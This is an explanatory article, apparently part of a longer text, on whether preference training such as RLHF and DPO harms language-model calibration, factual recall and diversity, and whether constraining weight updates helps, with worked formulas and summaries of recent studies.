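# Does Constraining the Update Subspace Preserve Calibration and Knowledge During Preference Training?

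## What does it mean to constrain an update during preference training?

Preference training adjusts a language model to favour responses that people, or a model standing in for people, judge to be better. It can also leave the model more confident than its accuracy warrants, worse on some questions of fact, or more repetitive. One group of proposed remedies restricts how training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training may move the weights in any direction that improves the preference score, whereas a constrained method permits only some directions. Its designers choose these in the hope that what the model learned earlier depends on the other directions.

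### From raw text to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to an enormous body of text by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $w_t$ is the token that actually came at position $t$. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the position adds 0.69 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the position adds 4.6. Confident mistakes are expensive.

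This stage produces a base model, which stores a great deal of knowledge but continues documents instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models it compares answer George W. Bush, but the base version of Llama 3.1 405B then drifts into Florida politics, an executive order and calendar trivia, while Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model with further training, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

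Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step towards the second kind of behaviour. Developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss but normally counting only the response tokens. According to Lambert, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is typically 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. This stage teaches the model to imitate good responses but includes no examples of what to avoid.

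A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. Human labellers chose the preferred response in early work, but a strong language model does so in most of today's popular public datasets. In both cases, the label records only which response the judge liked better. It carries no direct information about whether either response is true, or how sure a careful speaker would be of it.

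To learn from such choices, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. In this model, every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward gap of 2 gives about 88%.

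### The reinforcement learning objective and the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for a prompt and response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, pose the second step as a search for the weights $\theta$ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

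$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the model generates, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model with its own weights $\phi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the fine-tuned model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives them equally often, the divergence is 0.37 when the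 trained model has shifted to a 90–10 split. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto single high-scoring answers. The penalty is computed from output probabilities on the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. It does not restrict which weights can change, and it does not directly measure drift on prompts outside the dataset.

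The objective has an exact solution if one imagines a model flexible enough to reach it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 7.4.

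Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this solution and runs it backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt. It cancels. Putting the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability leaves the DPO loss:

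$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The average is now over the preference pairs in the dataset. The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred response, and $\rho(y_l)$ is the same factor for the rejected one. The loss falls as $\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$ increases. Training needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the language model.

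At the start of training, both ratios equal one and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, reaching a preference probability of 90% on a pair means multiplying the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, roughly 3.5 billion. Across responses of a few hundred tokens, this takes only a slight shift at each token. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the log-ratios grows, but it never reaches zero. It depends only on that gap, and Lambert notes that in practice DPO lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one faster. The formula does not specify where the freed probability goes.

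### Calibration, and three ways to read confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is a property of a whole population of answers and separate from accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

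$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, and 42 of them are correct, so accuracy is 0.7 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 24 are correct, so accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is zero. ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, all of it from overconfidence in the first group.

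ECE can hide errors, depending on how answers are binned. Suppose 36 of the 40 less confident answers in the same example had been correct. With separate bins, ECE would rise to 0.24, since the model would be overconfident on one group and underconfident on the other. With a single wide bin, the two errors would cancel and ECE would be zero. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model's predictions are informative. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that a model which gives each of four options a 25% chance on every question has zero ECE and 25% accuracy. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), is less likely to mislead, because its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy also has this property, and statisticians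 call such losses proper.

Both measures need a confidence for each answer, which researchers compute in several ways. On multiple-choice questions, Xiao and colleagues divide the probability of each option letter by the total for A, B, C and D. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens and usually correct for length.

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without access to token probabilities, by asking the same question many times and taking the share of the most common answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) uses a second language model to group responses by meaning before counting.

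One can also measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a percentage. Users read this verbalized confidence, along with hedges and refusals, rather than token probabilities. These statements can be badly calibrated even when the token probabilities are well calibrated, and vice versa.

Measured calibration can depend heavily on the prompt used when reading a model's confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question sets. They held each answer, its correctness label and its verbalized confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also requested a confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change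 reversed whether token or verbalized confidence had the lower expected calibration error. A claim that preference training harmed or preserved calibration is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt and the way of reading confidence were the same before and after training.

### Factual recall and diversity

Factual recall is a model's ability to answer factual questions correctly from what its weights store, without looking anything up. A standard test is SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions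 are faulty.

The share of questions a model leaves "not attempted" affects how to interpret its share of correct answers. In the original results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%, but of the questions it attempted, it got 44.5% right, against 38.0% for GPT-4o. A training stage that made a model decline more often could therefore lower its share of correct answers without removing any facts from the weights. Researchers who want to know whether knowledge survived need both the share correct overall and the share correct among attempted questions, because a model's willingness to answer can change for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

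Diversity is how much a model's answers differ, either across repeated samples from one prompt or across prompts. No measure of it is standard. Some studies count the share of distinct word sequences in a set of samples. Others convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between them, or they group responses by meaning and count the groups. These measures can give different results. For example, ten paraphrases of one plot can score high on variety of wording even though their content is the same. Temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is, directly affects all of these measures, so comparisons have to hold it fixed.

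Diversity and calibration overlap on factual questions. If a model gives the same answer in all 100 samples, its confidence as measured by sampling is 1 and its answers have no diversity, which is a fault only if the answer is wrong. A request to name a cat has no single right answer, so calibration scores don't measure the loss when a model's replies cover only a narrow range.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

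Machine learning researchers worried about this sort of damage long before preference training. Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on a sequence of tasks, and its central problem is catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a sharp decline on earlier tasks when the model trains on new ones. Ideally, one would minimise the loss on all tasks together, but the trainer typically has only the new task's data at each stage. Letting the weights move freely allows the model to learn the new task quickly but may overwrite what it learned before, while freezing them prevents both forgetting and learning. The field calls this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma.

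In preference training the loss of earlier abilities goes by the name of alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it for safety training as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}};\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}})-\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}};\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on the evaluation data $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}$, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ the weights before safety training and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the weights after it. If SimpleQA accuracy falls from 30% to 27%, the tax is three points. There is a separate tax for every choice of $\Phi$. The general capability score that Sun and colleagues report averages six benchmarks of truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so a model could keep that average and still lose calibration or variety.

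Sun and colleagues attribute only part of the tax to interference, in which weight changes that serve the new objective also disturb older abilities. Poorly chosen data, a badly specified objective, excessive refusal and optimiser settings can also contribute. A constraint on update directions acts mainly on interference, so it may leave these other causes in place. For example, if labellers like answers that sound certain, a constrained model that learns those preferences well will also learn to sound certain.

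### Directions in weight space

Much of a language model consists of weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ is a rectangular table of numbers that turns a layer's input, a list of numbers $h$, into an output $Wh$. The update is the weights after training minus the weights before it, $\Delta W=W_{\mathrm{after}}-W_{\mathrm{before}}$. For the same input $h$, training changes the layer's output by $\Delta W h$.

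The simplest nonzero update has rank one and is a column of numbers $u$ times a row of numbers $v^\top$. For an input $h$, it adds $u(v\cdot h)$ to the output, so the amount of $u$ added depends on how far $h$ points along $v$. If $h$ is at right angles to $v$, the update has no effect. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries and a rank of up to 4,096. A rank-16 update to it can be written as the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total, under 1% as many.

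A model's weights, written as one long list, mark a point in a space with one dimension per weight. An update is an arrow from one point to another. A subspace is the set of all arrows you can make by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in that set. For example, a flat sheet through the centre of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of a three-dimensional space.

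Three families of methods limit the update. Low-rank adapters, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freeze $W$ and learn only a low-rank change to it. Gradient projection removes from each training step the component along directions important for protected data, meaning the examples that define what the constraint should preserve. Null-space constraints confine the change to input directions orthogonal to every protected input $h$, so that $\Delta W h = 0$.

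The rank of a change is different from the number of dimensions in which it can vary. The identity matrix has full rank, but its multiples form a one-dimensional subspace. The set of all rank-one changes is not a subspace, because two rank-one matrices can add up to a matrix of rank two. The table compares rank and dimension for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using ten forbidden directions and 4,000 protected ones as illustrative numbers.

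| Limit on the change | Highest possible rank | Numbers free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Rank of at most 16 | 16 | 131,072 |
| Ten forbidden directions | 4,096 | 16,777,206 |
| Zero effect on protected inputs that span 4,000 of 4,096 input directions | 96 | 393,216 |

A rank limit greatly reduces the number of directions an update can use but lets training choose them, so a rank-16 change may still alter how the layer responds to the inputs that factual recall depends on. Forbidding ten directions barely restricts the update, and it is useful only if those directions are the right ones. The null-space limit gives an exact guarantee for this layer, but only for inputs within the span of the protected data, and only if the inputs reaching the layer stay the same.

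## Does preference training make models overconfident, and why?

RLHF can leave a model overconfident. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but that a model trained with RLHF was not. Changing only the temperature, to 2.5, largely corrected the RLHF model's calibration.

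A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before this conversion has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. At $T=2.5$, a model that gave 97% to one option and 1% to each of three others would give 67.5% to the first and 10.8% to each of the rest. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top answers and accuracy don't change. If a single temperature can repair calibration, the RLHF model must still have given its doubtful answers less probability than its safe ones, and its error was mostly that it overstated its confidence.

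OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) described the same pattern, with a pretrained model that was well calibrated until post-training. The report compared the model only before and after all of post-training, so it couldn't show which stage caused the loss of calibration.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the training stages separately. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on instructions paired with responses, and measured ECE on next-token prediction in ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, especially when the training data was machine-written. RLHF afterwards did little further damage. This finding complicates the usual view that preference training is to blame, although it comes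 from a single early model.

### What recent comparisons found

Xiao and colleagues measured multiple-choice calibration in four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main test set had 2,000 questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and elementary science. After alignment, ECE ranged from 0.142 for Vicuna to 0.201 for a DPO-trained Mistral model. Tulu, the DPO-trained Llama model, answered 62% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.195. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 82%. On a separate set of school science questions, ECE was lower in all four models, between 0.085 and 0.133.

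These figures do not measure the typical size of the problem, because Xiao and colleagues chose the models for their poor calibration. They passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. They tracked calibration from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to DPO only for the Llama model.

Users mostly ask for answers in words, so multiple-choice questions are an artificial setting. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. It measured confidence as the average probability of a response's tokens. The base model was better calibrated in all three families. The post-trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had ECEs of 0.341 for Qwen, 0.173 for Llama and 0.212 for Olmo. Size helped somewhat, as the post-trained 72-billion-parameter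 Qwen model had an ECE of 0.209.

Tan and colleagues then had each base model score the answers that its post-trained version had written. When they used the base model's token probabilities as the confidence, ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.112, 0.031 and 0.027 respectively. On Natural Questions, which draws on real search queries, ECE was between 0.23 and 0.32. This was well below the post-trained models' own 0.44 to 0.56, but it shows that a base model's probabilities are not reliable on every dataset. Average token probability is also a crude measure of belief in a fact, because a response with many predictable words scores highly even if the fact is wrong.

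Nakkiran and colleagues avoided that difficulty by estimating confidence from 50 samples per question at temperature 1. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

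Reasoning before answering disrupted calibration in a different way. Base models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. Researchers who let only one of two models reason could therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of training.

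The three studies agree on the broad pattern even though they measure confidence in different ways. All three use open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so they do not show how large the effect is in the strongest commercial models of 2026.

### Supervised tuning or the preference stage?

A comparison of a base model with a finished assistant combines the effects of at least two kinds of training, which are easily confused. Xiao and colleagues use Vicuna as their RLHF example, but they describe it in their appendix as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. That is supervised training, so Vicuna's ECE of 0.142 is better read as evidence that supervised tuning can leave a model miscalibrated.

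Olmo 2 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Tan and colleagues report the following ECEs for the 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA:

| How confidence was read | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
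| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

When confidence is measured by token probability, DPO increased expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.033, but the error was already large before DPO. The base model's ECE was only 0.027 when it scored the final model's answers, so supervised tuning probably caused most of the total increase. The last stage, which was not preference training because it rewarded answers that a program could check, added another 0.016.

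The other two rows change in the opposite direction. Judged by stated percentages alone, DPO would appear to have improved Olmo 2's calibration. The sampling row deserves less weight because it is based on semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers vary in meaning, which Tan and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled number is not a probability, and its definition does not tie it to the rate of correct answers.

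In Mistral 7B, by contrast, most of the harm to calibration came from the preference stage. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

The results may conflict because Mistral and Olmo 2 had different supervised training data, or because one study averaged token probabilities while the other counted sampled answers. Two model lineages are too few to tell which explanation is right. The evidence supports the claim that DPO can damage calibration beyond what supervised tuning does, but not that DPO causes most of the overconfidence in a typical assistant.

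In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence, from 0 to 10, after answering. Models with only supervised tuning gave a fairly wide range of ratings, whereas models trained further with DPO or with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) mostly gave high ones. They conclude that PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons in their own results. These comparisons covered six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

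The accuracy figures explain most of this puzzle. ECE for an overconfident model is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the reported ECE and accuracy gives its approximate average confidence. On grade-school mathematics with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. The sums are 0.985 and 0.996, so the model's stated confidence was close to 100% both before and after PPO, and ECE improved only because the model got more problems right. The same calculation gives higher stated confidence after PPO in all 12 comparisons. This calculation assumes that the model was overconfident in every group of answers used to compute ECE, but the result agrees with the shift that Leng and colleagues saw in the ratings themselves.

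PPO raised Mistral 7B's ECE on five of the six sets when the model answered directly, by at most 0.017. A DPO version of the same model had higher ECE than its supervised starting point in 6 of 12 comparisons and lower in the other 6. The preference stage therefore seems to raise stated confidence, but the supervised models were already so overconfident that ECE often doesn't reflect the increase.

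### From a majority preference to near certainty

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response more strongly than people do. The reinforcement learning objective can cause this even when the reward model matches people's preferences perfectly.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives

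$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is about 58. If the reference model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time, even though only six in ten judges preferred it. Real datasets can make the model even more confident, because they often contain only one label per pair, which doesn't show how many judges would have chosen the other response.

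Xiao and colleagues then propose that this collapse extends from pairs of responses to multiple-choice questions, so that the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This would raise confidence in both right and wrong answers, as they observe. But they worked with finished models and did not vary $\beta$ or the length of training to see whether calibration error rose with the degree of collapse, so the extension to answer letters remains a plausible hypothesis.

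The same formula suggests why a single temperature might restore calibration. If the reward rises in proportion to the reference model's own log-probability, $r=c\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the solution is the reference distribution raised to the power $1+c/\beta$, and dividing the scores by $1+c/\beta$ restores it exactly. Real rewards also depend on other things, such as tone and length, so a single temperature should recover only part of the original calibration. Sharpening the distribution can also make answers less varied, though a model may become more certain of facts without writing more repetitive stories.

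### Reward models that prefer a confident answer

Preference collapse concerns the probabilities behind an answer. Leng and colleagues find that reward models give higher scores to responses that express more confidence, which leads more directly to overconfident wording.

Researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response. In one condition, they gave the reward model two identical copies of a response, one with a random rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a rating from 0 to 3. The reward model consistently favoured the copy with the higher rating, whether people had preferred or rejected the original response. A DPO-trained model, whose probabilities imply a reward for each response, had the same bias.

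In another condition, Leng and colleagues attached the low rating to the preferred response and the high rating to the rejected one. The rejected response then scored higher than the preferred one substantially more often, so the bias was strong enough to override real differences in quality.

A bias in the reward model may not affect the language model much, because ordinary training prompts rarely ask for a numerical rating. To test whether it does, Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. They then ran PPO twice, once with the original reward model and once with a version they had corrected by fine-tuning it to prefer high ratings on preferred responses and low ratings on rejected ones.

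Llama 3 8B trained with the original reward model had an ECE of 0.222 on a set of common-sense questions and 0.096 on science questions. With the corrected reward model, the ECE was 0.121 and 0.027, and accuracy differed by less than a percentage point in each case. Because the two runs used the same prompts and starting model, this comparison is the closest thing to a controlled causal test in this literature, and it is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes overconfident ratings.

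Leng and colleagues also tried changing the reward during training. They removed the rating from a response, scored what remained as $\hat r$, and compared this score with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier ones. The final reward was

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, the same claim costs 0.8. Confidence pays only when the answer is better than usual. On the common-sense questions, this change brought ECE down to 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary PPO, with slightly higher accuracy. Scores on two tests of conversational ability changed little: 7.87 against 8.00 on MT-Bench, and 13.7 against 14.6 on Arena-Hard.

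This remedy still depends on the reward model giving good answers high scores. If the reward model scores a fluent falsehood highly, it will reward the language model for expressing high confidence in it. The experiments also use explicit numerical ratings, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary hedges such as "I think" or about token probabilities.

### Losing a loss that corrects confidence

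Nakkiran and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which starts from the fact that cross-entropy is a proper loss. Consider all the questions on which a model's confidence in its most common answer is $c$, and let $a$ be the fraction of them on which that answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every response that expresses the top answer, in whatever wording, by $e^t$, and rescale so that the total is one. Cross-entropy on the correct responses changes on average by

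$$\Delta(t)=\log(1-c+ce^t)-at.$$

At $t=0$ the slope of this function is $c-a$. If the model is overconfident, $c$ exceeds $a$ and a slightly negative $t$ lowers the loss, while if it is underconfident, a slightly positive $t$ lowers it. When $c$ equals $a$, the slope is zero, and because the function is bowl-shaped, $t=0$ gives the lowest loss. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best re-weighting lowers its confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

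Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no re-weighting of this kind, with $t$ chosen from the confidence alone, would lower its expected cross-entropy. The result holds for any model and any way of grouping responses, and they also prove an approximate version for nearly calibrated models.

The theorem does not establish that any trained model is calibrated. Two further links are needed, and both remain conjecture:

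- Pretraining must leave no easy improvement unused. If a simple re-weighting would lower the loss, training should already have found it. An earlier theorem supports a version of this for an idealised training process, but nobody has proved it for real language models.
- The re-weighting must be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely in any phrasing, the model has to adjust its very first token, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjustment from such estimates. That training would discover the circuit is a separate claim.

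They tested the whole chain indirectly. For five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of answer, they trained a small LoRA adapter to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the adapter predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The worst cases involved step-by-step reasoning, where a model usually can't determine its answer before working through the problem. This fits the conjecture, although 15 combinations on one set of mathematics problems are limited support. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining data, so it gives no reason to expect calibration on questions built around common misconceptions.

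DPO changes the quantity being predicted. Its loss is also a cross-entropy, but the target is the judge's choice between two responses. In the example of the 60–40 split, minimizing the loss makes the model's *implied preference* for A equal to 60%, which is a calibrated prediction about judges, but it also makes the model give A 98% of the time. The loss does not compare the model's confidence in an answer with how often that answer is right, so it does not correct overconfidence.

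The missing correction explains why a calibration error could persist, but not why the error would be overconfidence. Preference collapse could cause overconfidence in token and sampling probabilities, and biased reward models could cause it in stated ratings. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but it doesn't rule it out.

Supervised tuning fits this account less well, because it uses a proper loss and still worsened calibration in LLaMA and apparently in Olmo 2. One possible reason is that a proper loss protects calibration only on data like the training data. Another is overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that image classifiers often become overconfident because engineers keep training for accuracy after the loss on unseen data has begun to rise. Several passes over a small instruction dataset could have the same effect. Tan and colleagues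 list further explanations from earlier work, including the forgetting of features learned in pretraining. A constraint on the update would most naturally address this forgetting.

### Repairing calibration afterwards

If preference training makes models overconfident by removing a proper loss, restoring one should improve calibration. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four aligned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with cross-entropy on the correct letter. ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points, and also rose on the school science questions, which were not part of the training. GPT-4 preferred the recalibrated models' conversational answers to the originals' 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

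The repair used a rank-128 update, so a low rank did not prevent a large change in calibration. Calibration improved here because the loss rewarded it.

A fitted temperature did less well. It removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE on the main test set, less than the 2022 result might suggest. Tan and colleagues found that temperatures fitted with correct answers worked well on the question set that supplied those answers, cutting Llama's ECE on TriviaQA to 0.023. But when they applied the temperatures to other question sets, the same model's ECE was 0.089 higher on average.

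Xiao and colleagues also ask when calibration can be restored without losing accuracy. Their threshold is the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error. A model below this threshold is in what they call the calibratable regime, where it can in principle become perfectly calibrated while keeping its accuracy. Above the threshold, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error is unavoidable.

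The bound on the error uses target calibration error, the average gap between a model's option probabilities and those of the imagined target. At any accuracy, some model has a target calibration error of at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the threshold, so the bound is 10 points at 55% accuracy. The usual calibration error, computed option by option, cannot exceed the target calibration error.

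The division is useful as a description, but it predicts little. By definition, no model above the threshold can be perfectly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where the threshold lies for any real architecture. Because their repair worked, they infer that preference-trained models usually fall below it.

A second method, proposed for the upper regime, trains on the text of the questions as well as the answers and adds a penalty on calibration error. It repeatedly sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin, and trains the model to bring its confidence towards that accuracy. The Tulu model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090.

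Their ablation casts doubt on the penalty's value. For three of the four models, removing it changed ECE by less than 0.002 and raised accuracy by three to eight points. The penalty clearly improved calibration only for Vicuna, where it lowered ECE from 0.122 to 0.047 but also lowered accuracy from 83% to 60%. Most of the improvement over the DPO model therefore seems to come from ordinary cross-entropy training.

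Tan and colleagues found evidence that preference training may not destroy the information needed for calibration. They trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal activations to those of its base model, then passed the mapped activations through the base model's output layer to compute confidence. Training the map required up to 10,000 questions but not their correct answers, and the method did not change the post-trained model's responses. On TriviaQA, it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.212 to 0.031 for Olmo 2, from 0.173 to 0.039 for Llama 3.1, and from 0.341 to 0.139 for Qwen2.5.

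On question sets it had not seen, such a map had an ECE that was on average almost identical to that of maps trained on those sets. This is evidence that the map, despite having millions of adjustable numbers, did not just memorise how the base model treats certain questions. For these models, much of the base model's graded confidence seems to survive post-training in a form that a linear map can recover, even though the assistant's output probabilities no longer reflect it.

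## Does preference training erase facts or change how models answer?

A model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to give it as an answer. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, write the chance of a correct answer as a product:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{given when asked}\mid\text{stored}).$$

If a model stores 60% of the facts on a test and gives two thirds of those when asked, it scores 40%. If its score later falls to 30%, it could now store only 45% of the facts and still give two thirds of those, or it could still store 60% and give only half. A constraint that protects stored facts would help in the first case but may do little in the second.

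### Four reasons for a lower factual score

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly before preference training and 34 afterwards. The six facts may be gone from its weights, or the model may have declined those questions, answered them in a form the grader rejects, or learned to favour a fluent falsehood over a true answer that it still stores. Different measurements can distinguish these explanations.

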